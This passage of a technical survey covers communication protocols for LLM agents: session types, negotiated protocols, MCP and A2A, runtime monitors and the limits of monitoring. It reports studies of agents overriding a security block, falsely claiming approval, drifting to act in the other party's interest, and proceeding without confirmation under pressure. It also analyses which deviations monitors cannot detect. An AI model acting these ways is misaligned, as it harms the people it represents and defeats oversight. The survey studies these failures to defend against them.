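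Li, Hou and Yoshida trained five open models of 7 to 32 billion parameters on up to 10,800 pairs of a type and a subtype, and tested them on 100 other types. With both checks, 95.6% to 99.5% of the results were valid, compared with 49% to 66% without them. The main model scored 99.2%, which fell to 93.9% without the explanation of the rules in the prompt, 89.0% without the extra training, 60.4% without the two checks, and 9.7% with neither training nor checks. The checks roughly tripled the amount of text the models generated.

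These percentages leave out results with faulty syntax, which made up 2% to 5% of the output when the checks were on. They also depend on the checker that Li, Hou and Yoshida based Syntropy's own checks on, so high scores were to be expected. The exact rate matters little for safety. If an agent runs a sound checker on every finished proposal and keeps its old type when none passes, a poor model will waste more attempts than a good one but won't make the agent less safe.

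The test types were small, and their subtypes averaged about eight messages. The models also added or removed labels, an easier change, two to three times as often as they reordered messages.

Two larger general-purpose models, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, produced subtypes for only 18 and 4 of the 100 types, respectively, while the trained models covered all of them. The subtypes that the two larger models did produce were about as valid as Syntropy's. Every type is a subtype of itself, so all 100 had a valid answer, and a model could have covered them by copying its input. Both larger models received the same prompts as the smaller ones, but ran with default settings and no extra training. They might do much better in a loop like TraceFix's, where a checker reports errors and the model tries again.

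## Protocols that agents negotiate with each other

ZipperGen can give every role a finished program because one party runs all the roles. When a customer's agent contacts an unfamiliar merchant, no shared planner writes both programs, and neither owner runs the other's code. The two agents therefore have to agree on a protocol, and then each has to build its own side of it.

### Agora

*A Scalable Communication Protocol for Networks of Large Language Models* (Marro, La Malfa and colleagues, 2024) presents Agora, which lets agents negotiate their own protocols, mainly to reduce cost. A language model can answer a request phrased in almost any way, but calling one for every message is expensive. Ordinary code costs little to run but handles only the formats its programmer planned for. Agora agents therefore use natural language for rare exchanges. When a kind of exchange becomes frequent,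 they negotiate a protocol document, which describes the messages in plain text. Each agent's model can then write a routine, a piece of code that handles its side of the exchange without further model calls.

Agents refer to a document by its hash, a short code computed from the text, which in practice changes whenever the text does. An exchange works like this:

1. The sender transmits the document's hash, a list of places to download the document, and the body of the request. For a natural-language message, it leaves the hash empty.
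2. A receiver that doesn't have the document downloads it and checks that the hash matches.
3. The receiver answers with a routine, a model call or a mixture of both. If it can't use the protocol, it returns "rejected".

No central body has to assign names to protocols, and agents can reuse documents that others negotiated.

In the first demonstration, an agent that managed bookings for guided tours in London got weather forecasts from another agent. One ran on Llama 3 405B and the other on GPT-4o. In the published transcript, they agree on a protocol in three messages: a proposal, a detailed version and an acceptance. The request contains a date and a place, and the reply contains a temperature, an amount of rain and one of four words for the weather. Negotiating the protocol and writing both routines cost 4.3 cents, while each exchange in natural language cost about 2 cents, so the protocol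 was cheaper overall by the third use.

The second demonstration had 85 assistants and 15 servers, which offered services such as taxis and hotel rooms. After three exchanges of the same kind with a server, an assistant looked for an existing protocol, and after five it opened a negotiation. Over 1,000 queries, the model calls cost $7.67, compared with $36.23 in a network that used only natural language. Negotiation made up 6% of the cost, and checking whether an existing document suited the task made up 22%.

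The savings are large, but the demonstrations barely test the order of messages. Every query in the large network needed only one request and one reply, and the weather protocol has the same shape:

```
A → B : query . B → A : forecast . end
```

Some servers did call others before replying. A restaurant agent called a delivery agent, which called a traffic agent, but each had information only about its immediate partners, and no document described the whole chain. If the traffic agent had also needed an answer from the restaurant agent before replying, the three could have deadlocked like the two merchants.

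### One document, two programs

If two agents' documents have the same hash, their texts are identical, provided the hash function is sound. Agora uses SHA-1, but attackers can now construct two different texts with the same SHA-1 hash, so a dishonest author could give each agent a different document. A newer function such as SHA-256 solves this problem.

But agents with the same text may still write incompatible programs. Suppose C and M agree on a document that says "The merchant consults the approver and notifies the customer of the refund." M's model writes a program that notifies C only if the refund is approved, while C's model writes one that expects a notice either way. If the approver denies the refund, C waits forever, even though the hashes match and both programs follow a reasonable reading of the text.

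In *Self-Evolving Agent Communication Protocols*, a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, Emilov (2026) measured how often models read a protocol document differently, using a system called DelftClaw. Each protocol is a Markdown document with fixed sections for the messages, their exact encoding, the state an agent keeps, and worked examples. An agent that receives a document has a model turn it into Python code, in a restricted subset of the language with no access to files, the network or other processes. The agent adopts the code only if it reproduces every worked example. Otherwise, the agents go back to plain messages.

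A program can pass the worked examples and still violate the protocol. In the simplest protocol, a program must send back whatever text it receives with an exclamation mark added. The document's four examples test only how to encode a given text as bytes, so a program that forgot the exclamation mark would pass them all. Emilov therefore also ran the generated programs against each other and against hand-written versions, with both normal and awkward inputs.

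Three models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, compiled four hand-written documents into 360 programs. All of the programs passed the worked examples and behaved as the documents specified. They differed only in details of the records they stored, which the agents never send to each other.

Emilov then had the models write or extend the protocols themselves, which produced 720 documents. The model that wrote a document compiled it twice, and a different model compiled it once. Between 84% and 89% of the programs passed their examples. The table shows how often two programs from the same document behaved alike:

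| Protocol | Same model | Different models |
|---|---|---|
| Echo | 96% | 84% |
| Content | 86% | 76% |
| Payment | 92% | 92% |
| File transfer | 79% | 24% |

The file-transfer protocol, in which the receiver reassembles a file from parts and verifies it, was the most complex. When two different models compiled the same document for it, their programs behaved differently about three times out of four. Emilov concludes that a community should be safe if all its agents use the same model. Agents with different owners often won't use the same model, so the right-hand column matters more here. All three models come from the same company, and models from different companies might agree less often.

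### Negotiating and routing between existing standards

The Agent Network Protocol (ANP) also includes negotiation. According to *A Technical Taxonomy of LLM Agent Communication Protocols*, it has an identity layer for authentication and encryption, a "meta-protocol" layer in which agents negotiate how to communicate, and an application layer with standard descriptions of agents. Emilov points out that ANP does not identify negotiated protocols by a hash of their content. Its agents therefore can't use Agora's quick check that both have the same text. Emilov also found that neither ANP nor Agora limits what the generated code may do on the machine that runs it.

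*Framework for AI Agent Networks* (Zhou, Yao and colleagues, 2025), an expired working document of the Internet Engineering Task Force, builds on ANP for agents within one operator's network. Agents register their skills and the protocols they support. A coordinator can split a job into a "task chain", with constraints on the order of the tasks, and give each task to a different agent. The task chain is a kind of global description, but it orders tasks rather than messages. For example, if the chain requires a piano to be inspected before it is collected, the carrier still doesn't know whether to expect a message after a failed inspection.

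A simpler kind of negotiation selects from published definitions. In *A Layered Protocol Architecture for the Internet of Agents*, a 2025 proposal, one agent lists the "shared contexts" it supports, the other selects one, and the first confirms the choice:

```
A → B : hello . B → A : select . A → B : lock . end
```

This handshake is a small protocol that a compiler could check. A shared, machine-readable context defines the concepts and parameters of a subject such as travel, and the agents check the content of later messages against it. They can also add a concept to the context during the conversation, which creates the same risk as any protocol switch during a run.

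Software can also choose the protocol for all the agents in a system. *ProtocolBench* (Du, Su and colleagues, 2025) compared four agent protocols, Agora, ANP, A2A and ACP, using the same models, prompts and workloads for each. A team of agents worked through a queue of 1,000 requests in about 40 minutes with ACP and 55 minutes with the slowest protocol. Another test repeatedly shut down three of eight agents. Afterwards, agents using A2A found answers at 98.9% of their earlier rate, and those using Agora at 81.3%.

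Since no protocol was best at everything, Du and colleagues built ProtocolRouter, which assigns a protocol to each part of a system. It rules out protocols that fail a hard requirement, such as end-to-end encryption, then chooses among the rest by preference and past performance. With ProtocolRouter, recovery after the shutdowns took 6.55 seconds, compared with 8.00 seconds for the fastest single protocol.

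If two agents use different protocols, an adapter between them translates the format of each message without tracking earlier ones. That is enough if the protocols exchange the same messages in the same order and differ only in format. But it doesn't help if the buyer waits for the goods before paying and the seller waits for payment before shipping, because neither sends a message for the adapter to translate.

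### What MCP and A2A fix

Most agents use standards with fixed formats. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024, connects an agent to tools. Its July 2026 version removed the opening handshake and the session, as the Model Context Protocol (2026) release announcement explains. Each request now carries its own protocol version and the client's capabilities, so any copy of the server can answer it. If a tool needs a confirmation from the user, the server replies "input required", and the client repeats the call with the answer attached. In the notation of session types, an MCP conversation is now a series of tiny sessions between a client C and a server S:

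```
C → S : call . S → C : { result . end, inputRequired . end }
```

If the client never repeats the call, no server is left waiting. Earlier versions risked leaving a server waiting because they used open connections for such questions.

MCP also lets a tool describe its inputs precisely. In an example from the Agentic AI Foundation, the industry body to which Anthropic donated MCP, a bank's transfer tool accepts the details of either an internal account or an international transfer, but never a mixture. But these rules apply to one call at a time. If the merchant's model has the tools ask_approver and send_refund, MCP permits it to call send_refund before ask_approver.

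The server's programmer can prevent this. The Model Context Protocol announcement recommends that servers track state with handles, identifiers that one tool returns and the model passes to another. If send_refund required a handle that only an approval produces, the model couldn't pay before the approver agreed. But the model could still use the same handle twice, which linearity forbids in a typed program, so the server would have to record which handles it had accepted.

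In *Formal Semantics for Agentic Tool Protocols*, Schlapbach (2026) describes MCP in the π-calculus, a mathematical language for communicating programs, and notes that MCP tools do not declare their dependencies on each other. Schlapbach proposes an extension, MCP+, in which a payment tool, for example, can state that it "requires" the tool that creates an order, and proves that a tool never runs before the one it requires. The proof relies on each tool in the model waiting for a message from the tool it requires, so the guarantee does not extend to a server that publishes the declaration without enforcing it. The theorem also holds when two tools deadlock by requiring each other, since neither ever runs. Schlapbach leaves deadlock freedom among several agents to future work and suggests using multiparty session types for it.

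A2A, which Google developed, connects agents to other agents. According to a guide from the Agentic AI Foundation, a client using version 1.0 names a protocol version in every request and can check the other agent's published list of supported versions. Each piece of work is a task in one of nine states, such as "submitted", "working" or "completed", and the client's next step depends on the state. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* makes "opaque execution" a principle, which means that agents cooperate without revealing their plans or how their tools work.

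With A2A, the refund would be two tasks, one that C gives to M and one that M gives to A. C can find out whether its own task is finished, but A2A doesn't require M to wait for A to finish its task before completing C's. A2A leaves the order of messages among the three to M's program.

Older standards went further in this respect. KQML and FIPA-ACL, which predate language models, had reusable multi-step protocols, according to *LAP* (2026), a proposal for connecting agents to scientific instruments. One example is the contract net, in which an agent invites bids for a job and awards it to a bidder. But FIPA defined the meaning of messages by the agents' beliefs and intentions, which proved impractical to verify. Session types avoid this problem because they describe only the messages.

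### What a checkable negotiation would need

Emilov considered formal verification for the Delft experiment but rejected it, partly because a network without a central authority has nobody to certify a proof. Session types don't need an authority, because each agent can run the check itself. Most of the necessary parts already exist, but no current standard combines them.

#### A formal global type in the document

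The document would still explain in prose what the messages mean, but a formal global type would fix their order. The type could be written in Scribble, a language for writing global types. *An Evaluation of Communication Protocol Languages for Engineering Multiagent Systems* (2019) shows how Scribble derives a buyer's and a seller's local protocols from one purchase protocol. With a global type, C and M could no longer disagree about whether a notice follows a denial.

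The document also has to name the rules for projection and the kind of network it assumes. Agents that used different projection methods might disagree about whether a document was acceptable. For example, merging rejects the refund protocol in which M stays silent after a denial, while the automata method of Li and colleagues accepts it. The network matters because a program that sends messages early may be safe with queues but deadlock if each sender has to wait for its receiver.

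The proposal must assign a role to each agent, though the document need not. If both agents in the "ship first" trade took the buyer role, they would both wait for goods, even though they had the same document and projected it correctly.

#### A projection that each agent computes for itself

Before it accepts a document, an agent would carry out these steps:

1. Check the hash.
2. Confirm that the global type projects onto every role, including those that other agents will play.
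3. Compute its own local type.
4. Check its program against this type, or generate a new program from it.

The second step matters because a fault may be visible only in another agent's role. When M stays silent after a denial, merging fails only for C. If A checked only its own role, it would join a protocol that can leave C waiting forever.

In the fourth step, ordinary code can generate all the sends and receives from the local type and call a model only for decisions and message content. Two models could then not produce different message orders from the same document, but they might still differ on how to reassemble a file. The worked examples from the Delft design would still help with such details.

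These steps make an equal hash much more useful. If both agents apply the same projection rules to the same global type, their local types are compatible. The buyer and seller violated this premise when they each chose a different protocol.

#### A fixed protocol for the negotiation

The agents can't negotiate how to negotiate without end, so they need one protocol that all of them know and have checked in advance. For the refund, M could make the proposal, and G stands for the protocol in the proposed document:

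```
M → C : propose . M → A : propose .
C → M : { yes . A → M : { yes . M → C : start  . M → A : start  . G,
                          no  . M → C : cancel . M → A : cancel . end },
          no  . A → M : { yes . M → C : cancel . M → A : cancel . end,
                          no  . M → C : cancel . M → A : cancel . end } }
```

The last message to each agent is necessary because C doesn't receive A's answer. If C began right after saying yes, it might send its request and wait for a refund that A had never agreed to handle. Databases use a similar procedure, called two-phase commit, to ensure that several machines either all make a change or all drop it.

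If G has only these three roles, the whole conversation projects whenever G does, because the labels "start" and "cancel" differ, as in the protocol library. The theorems then cover the whole conversation, although nobody knew G when the programmers wrote the negotiation code.

Only M may make proposals here, for the same reason that the protocol library had only one selector. M can try another document after a refusal, but the number of attempts needs a limit, or the agents might negotiate forever. A buyer and a seller may still disagree about who should go first, but this now leads to "cancel" instead of a deadlock.

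The idea of fixed rules for changing rules is older than language models. *A Formal Specification of Dynamic Protocols for Open Agent Systems* (2010) describes a system in which agents can change a resource-sharing protocol while using it. The procedure for changing the protocol has its own formal specification, and an automated reasoning tool can prove properties of it.

Agents also have to consider their sessions with other agents when they negotiate, such as M's session with its bank. The document could include the priority numbers described earlier, so that each agent can compare them with its other commitments before agreeing.

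But M cannot tell from A's "yes" whether A ran the check or whether A's program will follow the protocol. Unless A provides cryptographic evidence, M can judge only by A's promise and the messages A later sends.

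## What happens when one participant leaves its role

An agent that has agreed to a protocol may still break it. Suppose C and A run programs that passed the check, but M's owner has given the merchant's role to a language model with free use of its tools, so nobody can check what M will send.

### Where the proof fails

The proof of conformance and deadlock freedom requires every program to fit its part of the remaining global type before each message. With M unchecked, the proof still covers C's request, because C sends it whatever M does. It fails at the next line, `M → A : ask`, because nobody has shown that M's program contains this send. M might send something else or nothing, and then there may be no global type that describes the remaining steps. M takes part in every message of the refund protocol, so the theorem guarantees nothing after the request. If A were unchecked instead,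 the guarantee would still cover M's question and would end where A has to answer.

Some theorems cover only part of a session. *Partially Typed Multiparty Sessions* (Barbanera and Dezani-Ciancaglini, 2023) lets a designer name participants that may get stuck without harm. In its example, one participant grants permissions on a social network and keeps listening for requests after everybody has the permissions they need. The theorem guarantees that the others can always continue. The type system also accepts any remaining code in such a participant once nobody else needs to communicate with it. In the refund protocol, A's code would therefore not be checked after its answer. M's code would still have to pass the check up to the last message, because C needs M until then.

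### Five deviations

Ghilezan and colleagues' model of queued messages has separate errors for an unknown label, a message that nobody will read, and a participant waiting for a message that nobody will send. These errors never occur if every participant's program has passed the check. An unchecked M can cause all of them, as well as damage that the model doesn't count as an error.

| What M does | Promise that fails | Who suffers | Who can notice |
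|---|---|---|---|
| Sends C "store credit", a label that C has no code for | Communication safety | C | C, on reading it |
| Sends C "refund" before asking A | Conformance | Whoever relies on A's approval | Neither C nor A |
| Sends C a second "refund" | No message stays unread | C, if it uses the channel again | C, if it keeps reading |
| Sends nothing after C's request | Deadlock freedom or liveness | C and A | Neither, with certainty |
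| Sends C "refund" with a false amount | None | C | Neither, from the messages alone |

When C's program reads "store credit", it finds no branch for this label and can stop with an error. A program that discards unknown messages would keep waiting for a refund. But C can't recognise every forbidden label. After a denial, M's type permits only "refusal", while C's type still offers both "refusal" and "refund", so C accepts either.

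C also cannot detect messages sent out of order. If M pays first and asks afterwards, C sees a request followed by a refund, and A sees a question followed by its own answer. Each has seen a legal run of its local type, so neither can find the fault alone. If A answered "deny", C and A could find the fault by comparing records. If A approved, they would also need reliable times for the messages. If M never asks, A keeps waiting for the question.

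A second "refund" arrives after C has finished, so it stays in the queue. It does no harm unless C opens another session over the same connection. C would then mistake the leftover "refund" for the answer to its new request, and the real answer would stay in the queue until the session after that.

A silent M has sent no forbidden message, since its messages so far are the beginning of a legal run. If it falls silent after A's answer, only C is left waiting. This is a deadlock if M has stopped altogether, but only a liveness failure if M's program is still busy. C can't tell whether M is silent or just slow, because the theory sets no limit on how long a message may take. Some type systems, such as the one in *Designing Asynchronous Multiparty Protocols with Crash-Stop Failures* (2023), handle participants that crash, but M hasn't crashed if it keeps running without answering.

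A participant can send false content without violating its session type. Suppose A approves a refund of $80 and M tells C that the amount is $50. The message has the right label, arrives at the right time and contains a number, as the type requires. The theory counts text in place of a number as an error, but not an incorrect number. M can mislead A in the same way, for example by describing a scratched piano as a broken one. C and A could find out by talking to each other, but the protocol has no message for this.

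### Faults of order and faults of reasoning

Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, sorted the failures in 1,642 recorded runs of seven agent frameworks into 14 types. The models included GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The table shows nine of the types, grouped by whether a protocol check could have helped:

| Type of failure | Share of failures |
|---|---|
| **A protocol could exclude at least some cases** | |
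| Repeating steps | 15.7% |
| Not recognising when to stop | 12.4% |
| Stopping too early | 6.2% |
| Restarting the conversation | 2.2% |
| Disobeying the assigned role | 1.5% |
| **A protocol check would usually miss it** | |
| Acting against one's own reasoning | 13.2% |
| Disobeying the task's requirements | 11.8% |
| Ignoring another agent's input | 1.9% |
| Withholding information | 0.85% |

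The first five types make up 38% of all failures, but the grouping is rough because an agent can also repeat a step in a loop that the protocol allows, or stop early by declaring unfinished work complete. Agents rarely disobeyed their roles openly, but such disobedience still mattered in ChatDev, a framework that simulates a software company, where changing the agents' roles raised task success by 9.4%. Cemri and colleagues suspect that better models alone won't remove such failures.

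Newer models still have trouble with order. *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) tested seven open-weight models, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K2.6, on written procedures that required between 2 and 50 tool calls. The tools did simple arithmetic and had meaningless names such as "tool_a", so a model could succeed only by following the procedure. The paper scored branch choice, number of calls and call order separately, among other measures, and every model did worst on the overall order of calls. These were single agents using tools, but a merchant model that calls send_refund before ask_approver makes the same kind of mistake.

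### Deadlocks over shared resources

*DPBench*, the source of the 90% deadlock rate for Gemini 2.5 Flash, is based on the dining philosophers. Five agents sit round a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and an agent needs both neighbouring forks to eat. All five run on the same model with the same instructions. They either choose their actions simultaneously or take turns. The tests date from early 2026, with 20 or 30 runs per rate:

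| Model | Deadlock, simultaneous | Deadlock, taking turns |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 25% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55% | 60% |
| Grok 4.1 | 70% | 25% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 77% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90% | 0% |
| Random choice | 13% | 0% |

When the agents acted simultaneously, no model deadlocked less often than agents choosing at random, though GPT-5.2's rate was not clearly higher. Identical agents tend to make the same choice at the same moment, so all five are more likely than random agents to reach for the fork on the same side.

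No agent broke a rule in these runs, because the rules allowed every move, but the agents had no protocol that prevented the circular wait. Gemini 2.5 Flash had no deadlocks in 20 runs when one extra paragraph in the prompt specified which fork each agent should take first, depending on its seat. Only asking the agents to consider what the others would do reduced the deadlock rate to 5%.

Claude Opus 4.5's deadlocks when taking turns had a different cause. *DPBench* also counts a run as deadlocked if it reaches the time limit before everyone has eaten enough. Opus chose to wait in about 36% of its actions in the deadlocked runs, compared with 11% for Gemini, and many runs ended with nobody getting a second fork or putting one down.

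Three rounds of messages prevented Gemini's deadlocks even though its agents did what they had announced only 76% of the time. A single round had almost no effect.

*Reward and Behavioral Measures of LLM Coordination in Dining Philosophers* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026), by the same researchers, tested newer models a few months later. Five agents took turns in a shuffled order for five rounds. Claude Opus 4.7 and Grok 4.2 deadlocked in 10% of 30 runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 30%, GPT-5.4 in 53% and the much smaller Qwen3-14B in 87%. The rules differed from those of *DPBench*, so the rates aren't directly comparable, but GPT went from one of the best results to the worst among the four large commercial models. Mistral-Small 24B deadlocked in only 17% of runs, but its agents ate no meals in any run, so a low deadlock rate may just mean that the agents are doing nothing useful.

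Agents also hold shared resources for much longer than ordinary programs do. *CoAgent* (2026) points out that a lock that lasts milliseconds in a database may last minutes while a model is working. Other agents then wait for the lock, and deadlocks become routine.

### Negotiations with a checking layer

*Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (Albayaydh and Zhao, 2026) introduces message formats for negotiation over A2A and MCP, and a software layer that checks each message before delivery and returns any that break a rule to the sender for correction. In the main test, two agents divided two goods, with 100 units of each. Each agent valued a different good twice as highly as the other, so the best deal gave each agent all of its favourite. Splitting both goods evenly would have achieved 75% of the best total value.

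| Model and measure | Free text | Fixed format | Fixed format with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B: deals reached | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B: value of those deals | 75% | 76% | 78% |
| Llama 4 Scout: deals reached | 93% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 4 Scout: value of those deals | 76% | 84% | 83% |

The fixed format was enough for the agents to reach a deal every time. The checks mainly made the results more consistent. The standard deviation fell from 15 to 8 percentage points for the smaller model and from 7 to 6 for the larger one. Albayaydh and Zhao don't report how many messages the layer sent back, so the study doesn't show how often the agents broke the rules or how well they corrected themselves.

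Three free-text negotiations with the smaller model counted as failures after a corrected rerun. In two of them, the agents had agreed, but not in the exact form required by the program that read the transcript, such as the word "ACCEPT" on its own line. This is the "store credit" problem in natural language. In the third, an agent added "ACCEPT" to its own counter-offer. A session type would rule out both faults, since it fixes the labels and lets an agent either accept or make a new offer, but not both at once.

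The checking layer does not prevent untruthful bids in an auction, because an untruthful bid is still a legal message. In one set of auctions, run with the layer on throughout, the winner paid the second-highest bid, so no bidder could gain by misstating what the item was worth to it. Llama 4 Scout's winning bid was its true value in all 30 runs. Llama 3.1 8B's winning bid was exactly its true value in only one of 30, although the right bidder still won every time.

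In a third test, three agents had to agree on exactly the same division of five tasks within six rounds, and succeeded in one of 24 runs. Albayaydh and Zhao attribute this partly to the difficulty of the task and partly to their setup. Both models are far weaker than the best available in 2026, so the exact rates matter less than the kinds of fault.

### Agents that work for different owners

Recent models make similar mistakes in more realistic settings. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026) examines more than 2,500 runs in which agents worked for different people or organisations and could communicate only through messages. The models included Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 and Grok 4.6. The researchers identify which failures occur but don't claim to measure how often each one does.

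Several of these failures are violations of order. In one software task, a security agent answered "BLOCK" because a package was malicious, and the release engineer shipped the code anyway, much as M might pay after a denial. Lead agents often submitted their final document before receiving the information they had requested, especially in larger teams. Others kept asking for information after hearing that it was unavailable, and some teams repeated such requests without ever submitting anything. A protocol could prevent the first two faults by making the later step depend on the reply, and the third by limiting the number of requests.

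In one contract negotiation, an agent reported "Approved and filed", but its lead could find no record of an approval. A protocol check would not have caught this. The recipients of such claims are unlikely to catch them either, since no agent in any of the runs fetched a document again or repeated a query to test what another agent had told it. Even agents that noticed a contradiction often did nothing about it. One shopping agent heard from a merchant that an item would be back in stock in 18 days, saw a warehouse list with units available, noted the discrepancy and gave up the purchase.

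### Stronger models, long conversations and pressure

Stronger models don't consistently deviate less. Llama 4 Scout bid more truthfully than the smaller Llama model, but results on the dining philosophers problem showed no such clear pattern. The failure to verify other agents' claims occurred with every model that Shekkizhar and colleagues tested.

*Echoing* (Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, studied agents that take on the other side's role. It covered more than 2,500 conversations, mostly between customers and sellers of cars, hotel rooms or supplies. In one of them, a customer's agent began to talk like the hotel and proposed a package, which the hotel's agent accepted. Agents changed roles in this way in 5% to 70% of conversations, depending on the model and the setting. GPT-5 had the lowest average rate among the reasoning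 models, but the small Llama 3.1 8B, at 11.5%, also did better than many larger models. More reasoning effort did not lower the rate, which averaged about 33% at low, medium and high effort.

The role changes typically appeared after seven or more turns, so a short test could miss them. Checking only for a completed transaction would miss them too, since 93% of all conversations ended with one. A protocol check would detect a customer's agent that sends an offer only the seller may make, but not one that sends a legal "accept" because it has started to act in the seller's interest. Requiring structured responses reduced the rate of role changes to 9%.

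Training can improve compliance, but the choice of reward matters. Elkoussy and Perez trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, with a reward based mainly on whether it followed the procedure. Its compliance rose by 17.5 percentage points and its accuracy by 38 points on kinds of procedure it had not seen in training. Hasan and BusiReddyGari trained Qwen3-14B with a reward that gave a large bonus for avoiding deadlock, whether or not anyone ate. In the training run they evaluated, the model deadlocked about as often as before (90% of runs, compared with 87%), and its agents ate even less.

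Pressure from the other participant can also make deviations return. Claude Haiku 5.5 always waited for a "yes" from simulated airline customers who cooperated. When Sikaroudi had the customers demand a change without confirming it, the model went ahead without a "yes" in 29 of 128 runs.

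## Enforcing a role at run time with monitors and restricted choices

Ordinary code can check a merchant agent's messages against its local type, although nobody can check the agent's weights that way. The code can run outside the agent and block messages that violate the type, or run between the model and its tools and offer only the steps that the type allows at that moment.

### A monitor for the merchant

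A local type contains everything needed to build a monitor. Each point in the type becomes a state, each message becomes a transition to another state, and a loop becomes a transition back to an earlier one. M's local type in the refund protocol gives six states:

| State | Legal messages | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "request" from C | 2 |
| 2 | "ask" to A | 3 |
| 3 | "approve" from A | 4 |
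| 3 | "deny" from A | 5 |
| 4 | "refund" to C | 6 |
| 5 | "refusal" to C | 6 |
| 6 | none | |

The monitor starts in state 1 and changes state with every message M sends or receives. Any message that the table does not list for the current state is a violation. M is at fault if it sent the message, and another participant is at fault if M received it.

The monitor catches most of the merchant's possible deviations. No state allows "store credit". If M tries to pay before asking, the monitor is in state 2, where only "ask" is legal. If M sends a second "refund", the monitor is in state 6, where no message is legal. If M sends "refund" after a denial, the monitor is in state 5, where only "refusal" is legal. A monitor on C would miss this last fault, because C's local type accepts either message. The check therefore has to happen at M's boundary, and if another company runs M, C has to rely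 on that company to run the check.

The monitor does not stop two deviations. It accepts a refund with a false amount, and if M never asks A anything, the monitor stays in state 2 with nothing to block.

*On the Monitorability of Session Types, in Theory and Practice (Extended Version)* (Bartolo Burlò, Francalanza and Scalas, 2021) compares two ways to connect a monitor. A proxy monitor receives every message, checks its label and the type of its content, and only then forwards it. This protects the receiver, but it delays every message, and the conversation stops if the proxy crashes. An observer monitor gets reports from a trusted participant about what that participant has sent and received. This causes no delay, but a wrong message has already arrived by the time the monitor flags it. The proxy is the better choice for a refund, which is hard to take back.

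### What monitored networks guarantee

Bocchi, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Monitoring networks through multiparty session types*, give every participant a trusted monitor that checks incoming and outgoing messages and drops those that violate the protocol. A participant whose program has passed a static check doesn't need a monitor, so checked and unchecked programs can work in the same session. The research was partly for a network of ocean sensors, in which monitors regulate third-party programs.

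Their safety theorems state that a monitored program respects its local type whatever its code does, and that a network of monitored programs as a whole respects its specification. Transparency means a well-behaved program behaves the same with a monitor as without one. A stronger theorem, session fidelity, states that the overall flow of messages follows the global type.

These results require the global type to project onto every role. They also require both the sender and the receiver of a message to know every value mentioned in a condition on its contents, because otherwise one of their monitors could not evaluate the condition. For example, a designer cannot require that M's refund not exceed the amount A approved, because M's monitor has both amounts but C's has only the refund. Static checking requires only the sender to know the values, since the receiver can trust a sender that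 has passed the check.

Bocchi and colleagues do not list deadlock freedom among the properties of monitored networks, although they name it as a standard property of statically checked ones. A merchant that stops sending messages still satisfies the safety theorem, even though C waits forever.

Monitors also depend on a shared protocol. *NEST* (2026), which places session-type monitors in the network, requires that these monitors never reject a message when all participants follow their types. This holds only if the types are compatible, so that every queued message eventually gets read. In the earlier example, where only M's side knows about the new receipt step, C's monitor would reject a message that M's monitor had accepted. To limit the number of states a monitor has to track, *NEST* also assumes half-duplex communication, in which two participants don't send to each other at the same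 time.

### Black boxes

Bocchi and colleagues describe each participant as a process with known code, whereas van den Heuvel, Pérez and Dobre (2023), in *Monitoring Blackbox Implementations of Multiparty Session Protocols*, work only with a participant's observable behaviour. They assume that a participant does not compute forever without sending or receiving, is never ready to send and to receive at the same moment, and does nothing after it has ended. An LLM agent that may either read its next message or interrupt with one of its own would break the second assumption. The code around the model can prevent this by blocking the agent from sending whenever its type calls for a receive.

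Their monitors also pass information to each other. When A answers M, M's monitor forwards the label "approve" or "deny" to C, because C's next message depends on it. C's monitor can then reject a refund that follows a denial. Forwarding labels also makes some protocols workable that projection rejects. If M's owner leaves out the refusal message, M's monitor still forwards the denial to C, so C can stop. The forwarded labels have the same purpose as ZipperGen's control messages, and C's program has to accept them too.

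The main theorem, soundness, assumes that every monitored black box "satisfies" its role. To do so, it must

- send only what its role permits,
- handle every message that its role may receive,
- end only when its part is over, and
- never idle when it is its turn to act.

If all participants satisfy their roles, the network can always continue to a state that some later stage of the global type describes, and no monitor reports an error. Van den Heuvel and colleagues prove transparency under almost the same premise, provided that the protocol allows the incoming messages.

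Such a network does not get stuck, but only because the premise excludes a participant that stops in the middle. The premise is also impossible to confirm for an LLM agent, because it covers everything the agent might do in any run and a monitor sees only the current one. If the merchant is unverified, the monitors ensure only that the first wrong message causes an error instead of passing unnoticed. Bocchi and colleagues need no premise about the participants' behaviour for their safety theorem, because their monitors suppress wrong messages. But van den Heuvel and colleagues point out that safety is only the absence of misbehaviour, not the correct behaviour that soundness is about.

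The method is practical enough for ordinary web services. Its toolkit, RelaMon, monitors applications written in any programming language, and one example includes a closed-source weather service.

### What no monitor can detect

Bartolo Burlò and colleagues call a monitor sound if it flags only programs that would fail the type check, and complete if it flags every such program in at least one run. They show how to derive a sound monitor from any two-party session type, and prove that no monitor for a black box can be both sound and complete for any type except the trivial type `end`.

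The proof uses a type that begins with a send, such as C's, and a program that stops immediately. The program fails the type check, so a complete monitor must flag it. Since the program does nothing, the monitor must be able to flag it without observing any action, and could therefore flag a correct program too.

Receiving causes a similar problem. A customer program that can handle "refund" but not "refusal" would fail the type check. As long as the merchant sends only refunds, the program behaves exactly like a correct one, so no sound monitor can flag it. When a refusal comes, the program doesn't receive it, and the monitor detects only inactivity.

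Bartolo Burlò and colleagues prove a weaker form of completeness. If a program fails the type check and has no unreachable code, it gets stuck through its own fault in some run. But the monitor reports an error only if the program sends a message with the wrong label or content. In the other cases, the conversation stops without an error report. A monitor could recognise some of these cases if it also received a signal that the program had crashed or treated the session as over. If the program and the monitor are each waiting for the other to send, even a time limit can't reliably show that the program is at fault, because it would sometimes flag a program that is correct but slow.

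### Typed and untyped code in one program

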